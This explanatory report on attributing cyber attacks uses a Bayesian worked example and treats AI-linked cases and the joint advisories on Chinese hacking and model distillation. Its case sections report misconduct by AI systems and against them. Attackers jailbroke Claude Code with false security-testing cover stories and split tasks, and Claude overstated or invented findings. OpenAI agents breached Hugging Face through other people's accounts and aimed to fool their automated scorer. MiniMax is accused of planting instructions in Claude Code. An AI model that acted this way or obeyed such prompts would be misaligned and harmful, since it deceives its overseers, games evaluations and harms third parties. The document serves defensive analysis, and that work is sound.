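Now suppose the second clue is a report by another security firm that examined the same program and noticed the same resemblance. Anyone who looks at the program will see the resemblance, so the analyst would have expected that report whoever was responsible. The figure therefore stays at about 63%, and would stay there even if five more firms published the same finding.

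| Assumption | Odds that state A did it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No clues yet | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| First clue, however many firms repeat it | 12 to 7 | 63% |
| Two independent clues | 36 to 7 | 84% |
| Two independent clues, but the first is easy to forge | 18 to 7 | 72% |
| Two independent clues, starting from 10% | 12 to 9 | 57% |

The fourth row of figures allows for a false flag. Suppose the analyst's ratio of 4 came from expecting the resemblance in 80% of cases where state A was responsible and 20% of cases where it was not. If other attackers would plant the resemblance in a quarter of the cases where it would not otherwise appear, the 20% rises to 40% and the ratio falls to 2. The matching header in Olympic Destroyer seemed to justify an enormous ratio because it was unique to Lazarus, but anyone with a Lazarus file could copy it.

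The last row uses a different prior, the analyst's estimate before she sees the clues. Two competent analysts with different priors can agree about every trace on the network and still disagree about whether state A was responsible. The prior can also cause double counting. If an analyst chose 30% because state A is known to want AI research, she can't then count the theft of AI research as a new clue.

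All these numbers are invented, and real analysts have no way to measure a ratio of 4. Rid and Buchanan warn that mathematical formalism in this field can hide a lack of insight behind false precision. The arithmetic still helps show which assumption a conclusion depends on, which is close to what a confidence level describes. Confidence is a judgement about the evidence behind a probability such as the 84%. An analyst who has the logs and has checked that her two clues come from separate sources might report that 84% with high confidence. A colleague who has only read about the clues in the press might also reach 84% but report low confidence, because he can't rule out that one was forged or merely repeats the other.

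Published attributions also need to be checked for shared evidence. Google and CrowdStrike both linked the Axios attack to the same North Korean group. The two attributions support each other if CrowdStrike had its own evidence, such as traffic from other victims, but if both companies simply recognised the backdoor, they relied on the same clue. News reports can share a source too. Reuters and the Hindustan Times relayed The New York Times's account of the breaches at US agencies, so all three articles relied on the same unnamed officials.

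### What an AI developer can see

An AI developer whose model is used to attack other people has different evidence from an investigator with access to the victim's network. It can read the prompts, in which the attacker states what he wants, lists his targets and perhaps invents a cover story. It can also see the account's registration details, means of payment and connecting addresses, some of which other accounts may share. A bank and a ministry in different countries have little reason to share information about attacks, but a developer may notice one user attacking both. Account data also helps to identify companies that copy a model's abilities, and Anthropic has used it to attribute distillation campaigns.

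The developer doesn't see the victim's network and, unless the victim helps, may not know whether an attack worked, what the intruder copied or which other tools the intruder used. The developer's own evidence can also mislead, because an attacker can use a stolen account, pay with someone else's card, connect through a third country and write prompts in a language other than their own.

Logs of an AI model's output can also mislead investigators. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Claude often overstated its findings during the GTG-1002 campaign and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery. An investigator who relied on those logs alone could have counted break-ins that never happened.

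### GTG-1002

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account on 13 November. The attackers had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days it banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate and worked with the authorities.

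Anthropic's role in the case was unusual for a company making an attribution, because it owned the tool the attackers used and none of the break-ins it described was into its own systems. Owning the tool gave it a detailed view of how the attackers worked. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. From the volume, speed and pattern of requests, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the use of stolen logins. There was some evidence that the attackers later passed their access to other teams, which suggests an organisation of some size.

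None of this identifies a country. In a summary, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. In the full report, it stated this as fact, without a confidence level. Security researchers outside the company correctly complained that it had published no indicators and had not explained the attribution. The 13-page report contains no file hashes, domains or internet addresses, and no explanation of why Anthropic thought the group was Chinese or how it knew that a government was behind it. China denied involvement.

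The published case is strong on the first of the four steps but contains almost nothing on the other three. Anthropic had good reason to treat the activity as one campaign, since it could watch the same system send the requests. But it did not match the campaign to any group that other firms track. A match would have been difficult because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on free security programs that anyone can download and wrote little malware of their own. "GTG-1002" is Anthropic's own label, and Anthropic has since used dozens of others like it. Such a label means little to outsiders until someone connects it to activity they have seen themselves. In the report, Anthropic identifies a state but no people or organisation.

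Anthropic may well have better evidence than it published. Registration and payment records could be revealing, and the authorities it worked with may have recognised the group. Anthropic would have sensible reasons to keep such evidence private, such as protecting its users' privacy and not teaching attackers how it detects them. But it did not give those reasons in the report, and it could have described the type of evidence without releasing it. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had said the attack peaked at thousands of requests per second. The attack actually involved thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The correction did not add indicators or a basis for blaming China.

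Outsiders therefore can't judge whether Anthropic's high confidence was justified. They can't ask the victims either, because Anthropic named none of them. The company also had a commercial interest in how readers responded to its report, in which it argued that security teams should use AI, including Claude, for defence. The attribution to China may still be correct, but for now the only public basis for it is Anthropic's word.

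### The Hugging Face breach

Eight months later, AI agents attacked an AI developer. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an intruder had reached part of its production systems, some internal datasets and several credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system that carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The intruder stole cloud credentials, moved through several internal clusters over a weekend and kept shifting its control servers between public services. Investigators had to separate the real damage from decoy activity.

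Hugging Face did not attribute the intrusion to a state, although the campaign was large, patient and technically skilled, and a foreign intelligence service might well want to enter a company like Hugging Face. Anthropic had recently attributed a campaign with some of the same features to China. Hugging Face's team used an AI model to reconstruct the sequence of the intrusion in hours from more than 17,000 recorded events. That completed the first step, but the company did not know which model powered the agents and named no operator. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* mentions "days of speculation" before it was known who was responsible.

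OpenAI identified its own agents as the source of the Hugging Face breach. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. On 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) said so publicly. It had been testing the agents' hacking ability internally. Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role only that week, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026).

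Investigators who followed the network addresses in the victim's evidence would have come first to businesses that had nothing to do with the attack. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had used other people's accounts on four outside services, one as a relay and another to store data. They had also launched attacks from a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left unsecured. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had to amend its technical account to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal itself.

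The motive would have been harder still to guess. OpenAI at first said the agents had broken in to find the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that studied the agents' records at OpenAI's request, later concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. An analyst choosing between China, Russia and a criminal gang would not have considered this. In the worked example, the remaining 70% covers every explanation other than state A, and it is easy to forget that these include ones nobody has thought of.

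Even though the operator was known, people disagreed about how to describe responsibility. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to saying that an AI had acted on its own, because people at OpenAI had decided to switch off certain safeguards for the test. OpenAI said that nobody there had told the agents to attack Hugging Face and that it didn't learn of the attack until a week later. Investigators could tell from logs which machines sent the commands, but not how much blame belonged to the company.

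The accident shows that skill and scale do not by themselves point to a state. One accident doesn't make states unlikely suspects, though, and few attackers have access to an unreleased model with its safeguards reduced. Skill and scale were once better clues because a broad campaign against well-defended targets needed a large team of experts, and governments were among the few employers that could keep one. Anthropic likewise warned in its report on GTG-1002 that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now potentially run attacks of that size. An analyst who would once have multiplied the odds by 4 on seeing such a campaign might now multiply them by 1.5, which would raise the probability that state A was responsible from 30% to only 39%.

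## How do agencies write a joint advisory, and what did the one on AI developers say?

Anthropic could decide by itself whether to blame China for GTG-1002 and how much evidence to publish. A joint advisory needs the consent of every agency that signs it and of anyone who supplied secret evidence for it. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies published a joint advisory that accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models through distillation. They used a format that agencies had developed for cyber intrusions, and parts of it fit distillation poorly.

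### The parts of a joint advisory

The August 2025 advisory *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide*, from the NSA, CISA, FBI and partners, shows the usual format. It describes hackers who had been breaking into telephone companies, government bodies, hotels, and transport and military networks since at least 2021. Security companies call much of this activity Salt Typhoon.

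Twenty-three agencies from 13 countries signed the advisory. Four are American: the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center. The others come from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. The advisory lists them all as "authoring and co-sealing agencies". A co-sealing agency puts its seal on a text that others drafted, but the list doesn't show which agencies drafted this one and which co-sealed it. The agencies said they had seen the activity in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, and named no other countries. A reader can't tell whether Finland's security service, for instance, contributed its own evidence or only endorsed what its allies had found.

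Every page carries the label TLP:CLEAR. CISA also numbers each advisory by date. This one is AA25-239A, from the 239th day of 2025. The advisory on distillation is AA26-251A, as WaterISAC noted when relaying it.

The attribution follows the executive summary. The agencies called the hackers "state-sponsored" in the title and again in the first sentence, without qualifiers such as "likely" or "suspected". They linked the operations to "multiple China-based entities, including at least" three companies: Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. The NSA repeated the three names in its press release. According to the agencies, these companies sell cyber products and services to China's intelligence services, including units of the People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of State Security. This is more specific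 than most attributions, but the agencies did not say which company carried out which intrusion or who in the government asked for it.

The agencies chose not to use any security company's name for the group and wrote that they would call the hackers "APT actors", short for "advanced persistent threat". But two search rules later in the document have one of those names, "SALT_TYPHOON", in their titles, which suggests that different people wrote different parts.

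The longest part of an advisory explains how the attackers work. The agencies tagged each technique with a code from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. T1190, for example, means exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing system. The agencies used T1562.004 for the hackers' technique of adding their own address to a router's list of permitted addresses. A defender can look up the code and check whether her monitoring would detect the technique, even if the hackers have since changed servers.

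The agencies said they had seen no use of previously unknown software flaws. In many cases they couldn't tell how the hackers had first got in. They called this "a critical information gap" and asked victims to send details.

The advisory then lists its indicators: about 90 internet addresses, the hashes of four programs for moving stolen files, two rules for searching files and one for searching network traffic. CISA offered the list as a download in a standard format that security software can read. The addresses date from August 2021 to June 2025. The agencies warned that some might no longer belong to the hackers and recommended investigating an address before blocking it.

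The mitigations are the steps an advisory recommends to defenders. In this one, the agencies recommended fixing five known flaws first and checking router settings regularly. They also advised victims to establish the full extent of a break-in before closing accounts, since an intruder who notices the clean-up can hide in a part of the network that nobody has examined.

An advisory ends with contact details because the agencies want readers to send them information. In their advisory on the Nanjing group, the FBI, NSA and CNMF asked victims to report the date, time and place of an incident, the type of activity, the number of people affected, the equipment involved, the organisation's name and a person to contact.

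### How secrecy and agreement shape the wording

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a Chinese intelligence officer tells a front company to steal Aldergate's research notes. The NSA can't publish the message without revealing that it can read the officer's communications. The agency that collected a secret normally decides whether others may release it and in what form. The NSA might refuse, allow only the conclusion that the front company was "linked to" the intrusion, or wait until the FBI finds the same link in something it can discuss openly, such as the rental records for a server. If the message came from an ally, the ally would have to agree too. Aldergate also has some influence, because companies will be less willing to ask an agency for help if it exposes those that do.

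The 2025 advisory looks like the result of such choices, although the agencies did not describe how they drafted it. They printed the hackers' router commands in detail but named no victims and gave no evidence for the link to the three companies. The technical details could have come from victims' machines, and the agencies credited "various government and industry investigations". The link to the companies may rest on sources the agencies can't reveal. They also warned that their advice might change as "ongoing coordinated operations dictate", so they were apparently still acting against the hackers and had another reason to withhold information.

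The need for signatories to agree has a similar effect. If one agency thinks Salt Typhoon and the hackers in its own files are the same group, and another thinks they only share some tools, both can sign a statement that the activity "partially overlaps". "Including at least" works in the same way when one signatory wants to name four companies and another will accept only three. But such phrases can also simply describe incomplete evidence, and readers can't tell from the published text alone whether a cautious phrase reflects doubt, secrecy or diplomacy.

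The 23 signatures also don't mean that 23 agencies confirmed the finding independently. An agency that signed after an American briefing added no new evidence, just as the second security firm added none in the worked example. Its signature does show that its government was willing to accept the diplomatic consequences of accusing China.

### How a company complaint became an official accusation

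The accusation about distillation first came from the companies that sell access to the models. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI announced in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it had investigated. In February 2026 OpenAI made the complaint in a letter to the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with China. At a committee hearing in April, Yusuf Mahmood cited the letter and testified that Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar accusations.

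The most detailed company report is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time.

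| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | What Anthropic based the attribution on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Request metadata traced to specific researchers; shared payment methods and timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
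| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic claimed high confidence in all three attributions, and in some cases other companies corroborated them after seeing the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic explained these attributions better than the one it gave for GTG-1002. It described the kinds of evidence it had, which led to named companies and, in DeepSeek's case, to particular researchers. Outsiders still can't check the attributions, because Anthropic published no account records and only one sample prompt, which it had rewritten to resemble the real ones.

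The evidence of who sent the requests is stronger than the evidence of why. Anthropic reasonably inferred the purpose from the pattern of requests. One request for a carefully reasoned data analysis proves nothing, but tens of thousands of near-copies, spread over hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at one narrow skill, look like an attempt to produce training data. However, the resellers mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers, so some of the 16 million exchanges could have come from people who wanted to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

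Anthropic also had a stake in the conclusion. It supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China, and good Chinese models make those limits look useless. In the same post, it argued that much of the Chinese models' progress came from American models, so the limits were working.

On 23 April the White House adopted the accusation when Michael Kratsios, the director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal agencies. According to PC Gamer, he wrote that the government had information about industrial-scale campaigns by "foreign entities, principally based in China". ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that he described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and the use of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. He promised to share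 intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies.

An entity based in China may have no connection to the Chinese government. Reporters soon ignored that distinction. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* attributed the campaigns to "China-backed actors", and ASIS International's headline attributed them to China itself. The Chinese embassy called the memorandum "pure slander".

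CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot in June of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By September, the government had already made the general accusation and at least one specific one. The advisory added more companies and much more detail, and it had the authority of the agencies that normally write about hackers.

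### The advisory of September 2026

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that since at least late 2024, and "likely with Chinese government awareness", the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies objected to the use of distillation on a huge scale, against the providers' terms, and as the core of how these companies develop models, not to distillation as such.

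In the attribution section, the agencies allege that DeepSeek used American models to produce training data for its V3 and R1 models, in areas ranging from legal work to creative writing. Moonshot allegedly drew on GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and on Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. Alibaba allegedly wanted to improve its models' software engineering and customer service, and StepFun its models' coding. Z.AI had allegedly distilled billions of tokens from recent OpenAI and Anthropic models by mid-2026. The agencies also accused MiniMax of planting instructions to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product.

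The agencies described the methods in terms similar to those in Anthropic's post. The companies simultaneously sent requests directly to the developers, through cloud providers and through services that bundle many models. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them. They also used grey-market resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where a request comes from. When a provider blocked one route, software moved the traffic to another.

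The agencies classified these methods using ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists ten ATLAS headings, including resource development, access to the AI model, privilege escalation, discovery, collection and exfiltration. The agencies added that the companies also used techniques that ATLAS doesn't cover, such as the reseller market. According to Paganini's *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (2026), they took this as a sign of heavy investment and "operational maturity". But ATLAS may equally lack these techniques because it is still new, and buying subscriptions through a reseller because the developer won't sell directly isn't necessarily sophisticated.

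The indicators that Help Net Security and Paganini report are all patterns of account use. They include round-the-clock activity without the pauses a person would take, one account used from many addresses, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, and groups of accounts that act in coordination. Such patterns are harder to act on than a file hash because a large, legitimate customer can produce them too.

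The agencies recommended three immediate actions. Developers should detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. They should subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. And they should share findings with other developers, cloud providers and resellers, since a campaign spread over ten services may look small on each.

The advice about changing answers is unusual because a mistake may go unnoticed. Help Net Security reports that providers can limit how much reasoning they show, vary the style, or quietly move a suspect to a weaker model. A wrongly suspected customer might pay for worse answers for months without finding out, whereas a router owner who blocks an address by mistake causes an outage that someone will notice. Paganini warns that companies with many programmers on shared accounts could be wrongly suspected.

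| | August 2025 advisory | September 2026 advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 23 agencies from 13 countries | Three US agencies |
| Accused | State-sponsored hackers, linked to at least three companies | Six AI companies |
| Chinese government's role | Sponsor; its intelligence services are the companies' customers | Likely aware |
| Conduct | Breaking into routers and networks | Querying models against the providers' terms and training on the answers |
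| MITRE catalogue | ATT&CK | ATLAS, plus techniques outside it |
| Indicators | About 90 addresses, hashes of four programs, three detection rules | Patterns of account use |
| Main advice | Fix five known flaws, check routers, find the full extent before evicting | Detect, change answers to suspects, share information |
| Label | TLP:CLEAR | TLP:CLEAR |

No allied agency signed the 2026 advisory, although the agencies that did sign called for sharing information with "allied nations". Allies may have doubted the evidence, disliked the politics or never been asked. The simplest explanation is that the models involved all belong to American companies, whereas the router break-ins had affected several of the countries whose agencies signed the advisory about them.

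### Awareness is not direction

The agencies wrote twice that the Chinese government "likely" knew, using the word "awareness" once and "knowledge" once. US intelligence agencies follow an analytic standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, in which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%. If the word has that meaning here, the agencies allowed a 20 to 45% chance that the government did not know.

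It is also unclear what the government was aware of. OpenAI had publicly complained about DeepSeek since early 2025, and from 23 February 2026 any Chinese official could read Anthropic's accusations online. The government was therefore almost certainly aware of this year's campaigns in the loosest sense, but that means very little. The claim would matter much more if officials had known of the campaigns in 2024 or had received reports from the companies, but the agencies claimed neither.

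The agencies did not accuse the Chinese government of backing the campaigns, or claim that it had ordered or paid for them. In the passages about its role they named no ministry, military unit or official, although a year earlier they had named two bodies whose units bought services from the companies behind the router intrusions. CyberScoop described the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by Beijing. That is a plausible reading of Chinese industrial policy, but the agencies' phrase "likely aware" supports neither half of it. A government can know about something without encouraging it, and the agencies did not say they had ruled out direction.

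### Breaking the terms is not breaking in

The agencies wrote that the six Chinese companies gained "unauthorized access" and so violated the developers' terms of use. Anthropic called the accounts fraudulent, and opening thousands of accounts under false pretences may well be wrong or unlawful. But in the conduct described, the companies got answers from the developers' systems the way any customer does, and the agencies did not accuse them of taking model weights, source code or staff email.

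Some ATLAS headings use familiar security terms more broadly than usual. "Privilege escalation" usually means that an intruder has gained an administrator's powers over a machine, but in ATLAS it also covers jailbreaks. "Exfiltration" can mean collecting a model's answers. The catalogue includes a case study of the campaigns that Anthropic reported. PromptRiskDB's copy, *Model Distillation Campaigns Targeting Anthropic Claude*, breaks the campaigns down into seven steps and seven techniques. It lists no known software flaws, whereas the 2025 advisory starts with five.

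The evidence also leaves room for dispute about why Chinese developers used Claude. The agencies reported that MiniMax used Claude Code to write, analyse and improve its own software, as many companies do. Doing so from China breaks Anthropic's rules on where it may be used, but a company that has Claude fix its code isn't necessarily training a model on the result. Heavy use by a Chinese developer therefore has at least two possible explanations, software development and model training, and token counts can't distinguish between them.

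### The models that came too late

The advisory's weakest passage is about DeepSeek. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled 12 American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the 12, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available by then. The earliest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

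The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept the V3 name for several successors, including V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. That would explain most of the list, but DeepSeek can't have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, before Anthropic released it, so either the list or the period is wrong. The list appears in version 1.0 of the advisory, and no correction is known.

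The advisory also shows smaller signs of haste. It names "GPT-4 Nano", a model OpenAI has never sold, so the agencies probably meant GPT-4.1 nano. Their list for Moonshot, which CyberScoop counted as 18 models, includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana, Google's nickname for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI gives away that model's weights under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could have downloaded it without a reseller or false account.

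This suggests that someone combined lists from several sources without checking the dates, though it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek or Moonshot distilled American models. The error matters most for R1, whose success in January 2025 made DeepSeek famous. Readers will naturally take the passage to explain that success, but most of the models listed can't have contributed to it.

It is also unclear how much of the evidence is new. CyberScoop reports that the advisory lists "agentic reasoning", "coding and data analysis" and "computer vision" among Moonshot's targets, and all three phrases appear in Anthropic's February post. According to Paganini, the agencies wrote that Moonshot switched its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic had previously reported this about MiniMax. Both companies may have done it, or either the agencies or Paganini may have confused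 them. The advisory's overall figures, billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, are no larger than Anthropic's own. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges, which would come to 8 billion tokens at a modest 500 tokens each.

The advisory's allegations about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax may partly repeat Anthropic's findings. Its allegations about Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and about models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, must rest on other evidence, which could be data from those developers, American intelligence or both.

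### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day. Its spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but also offered talks between the two governments. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations, but said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated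 Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The agencies had already conceded that distillation in general is legitimate, so a general defence of it misses the point. They objected to the proxies, the shared accounts and the evasion of regional limits, which the ministry's published remarks do not address. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported the complaint that Washington was "smearing" an ordinary practice as an attack. That complaint fits Anthropic's post, which has "attacks" in its title, better than it fits the advisory.

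The charge of double standards is stronger. The spokesperson pointed out that American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese developers publish the weights of many models and often permit such use, while the American companies forbid it. In a closer parallel from the United States, Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. The source is OpenAI, which was in a legal dispute with Musk, but sworn testimony is better evidence than most of what either government has published. The advisory lists xAI's Grok among the victims. CyberScoop adds that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission.

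The ministry also objected that security agencies were intervening in ordinary commerce to protect private interests, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Comments by CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, gave that objection some support. He urged AI companies to protect themselves against campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", which is a concern about competition more than network security. The American answer is that a lead in AI is itself a matter of national security. Anthropic made a similar argument in February, warning that distilled models could lack the original's safeguards against misuse, such as making biological weapons.

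### How much distillation contributes

The agencies called distillation "the critical core" of the six companies' model development, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the amount the companies copied doesn't show how much it helped them. Most of the people who have offered an opinion on this are not neutral. Anthropic wrote that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, while acknowledging that distilling at this scale takes advanced chips. Kratsios argued that distilled models only appear to match the originals and rest on "fragile foundations". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, claimed on the day of the advisory that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" by distilling. If Kratsios and Bessent are right, distillation is less of a threat than the advisory implies.

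According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the main stage of training used 14.8 trillion tokens of text. If the company had distilled 10 billion tokens from American models, they would be less than 0.1% of that total, so distillation hardly matters when measured by its share of training tokens.

Developers use distilled answers mostly in the later stages of training, which use far fewer and better examples to teach a model to reason, write code or follow instructions. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples in one such stage and generating most of them with its own models. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek equal nearly a fifth of that number. Although they were under 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted for the three companies, they could have been useful if they were good and DeepSeek used them at the right stage. No one has shown publicly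 that it did. Mahmood told the House committee that DeepSeek had described using "external data" to improve R1, but external data can come from many places other than an American model.

A similar objection applies to the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's report states that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, so anyone who took it for the total cost of the model had misread it. But adding the purchase price of the data would barely change the figure. At $15 per million output tokens, Anthropic's 2025 price for its mid-range Claude models, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000. The agencies' argument works only if "true cost" means what American developers spent to build models capable of giving those answers. A distiller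 does avoid that expense, but it isn't a cost that DeepSeek left out of its accounts.

A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American answers and once without, and compare the results. Only the Chinese companies have the data to do that.

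## Which indicators and guidance help another AI developer defend itself?

A developer that hears about an intrusion at a rival wants to know whether the same intruder has been in its own network and how to keep the intruder out. File hashes and IP addresses can help it check for past intrusions, but they are much less useful for preventing new ones because an attacker can quickly replace both. Patterns of behaviour stay useful for longer, but legitimate users and employees produce some of the same patterns, so relying on them produces many false alarms.

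### How hard each indicator is to replace

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group it called APT1. Most of the excitement was about its finding that the group was a unit of the Chinese army. David Bianco, a security specialist, was more interested in how defenders were using the technical appendices. They were discussing the long list of domain names and loading it into their monitoring systems, but he saw much less interest in an appendix that described how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved.

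The ranking in *The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2013) shows why this was a mistake. It orders indicators by how much trouble detecting and blocking them causes an attacker. The table applies the ranking to the invented case, with a few details added.

| Level, from bottom to top | At Aldergate | What the intruder must do once defenders block it |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The hash of the small program | Change any part of the file |
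| Internet address | The rented server | Rent another server |
| Domain name | A domain the program contacts | Register and pay for a new one, which may take a day or two to work everywhere |
| Traces on a network or machine | An oddly spaced phrase the program sends to web servers | Work out what gave the program away and fix it |
| Tool | The program in all its versions | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
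| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Stealing a login, reading documents, then trying the model storage | Learn a new way of working |

Hashes are at the bottom because the smallest change to a file produces a completely different hash. They are still the most accurate indicators, since two different files almost never have the same hash, and a defender who finds a match can be nearly certain that she has the same file. The intruder's behaviour is at the top because a defender who can reliably detect it can do so whichever program or server the intruder uses.

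Bianco's ranking is an experienced practitioner's judgement, and he didn't measure how much effort any of these changes takes an attacker. It may also be out of date. He reasoned that losing a tool hurts an attacker because replacing it takes time for research, development and training. An attacker with an AI model that writes code may now be able to replace a tool with less effort, which would leave behaviour as the only level that is hard to change.

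Detecting behaviour is also harder than Bianco's pyramid makes it look. When an engineer's account logs in from a new place and reads a lot of documents, an intruder may be using it, or the engineer may be travelling and preparing for a new project. A detection that catches every intruder is of little use if it also flags much of the staff. In 2023, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense published a method, based on the pyramid, for building detections that are harder to evade. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) presents a later version, and its full title includes both "accurate" and "robust".

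Most indicators from the publicly known cases are near the bottom. Only three of the indicators Proofpoint published for the SweetSpecter emails, the network signatures, belong further up. The 2025 advisory on Chinese state-sponsored hackers includes a long account of their methods, which is probably more useful to a defender today than its ageing list of addresses. The indicators reported in the advisory on distillation are all at the top.

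### What one shared record looks like

Security teams can send each other indicators by email, but software can't easily use a paragraph of prose. Structured Threat Information eXpression (STIX) is a standard format for such information, developed by the US Department of Homeland Security and MITRE and now maintained by OASIS, a standards body. If Aldergate shared the program's hash in STIX 2.1, the record might look like this, with the hash shortened:

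```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--3f1c7a52-9b0e-4d6a-8c41-5e2f7d90ab13",
  "created": "2026-03-14T09:30:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-03-14T09:30:00.000Z",
  "name": "Program installed after theft of a staff login",
  "pattern": "[file:hashes.'SHA-256' = '9f2c...e41b']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-03-05T00:00:00Z"
}
```

The important line is the pattern, which describes what to look for, in this case any file with that hash. The other lines give the record a unique number, so that Aldergate can correct it later, and a date from which the indicator is considered useful. The record contains no attribution, and Aldergate can also leave out its own name.

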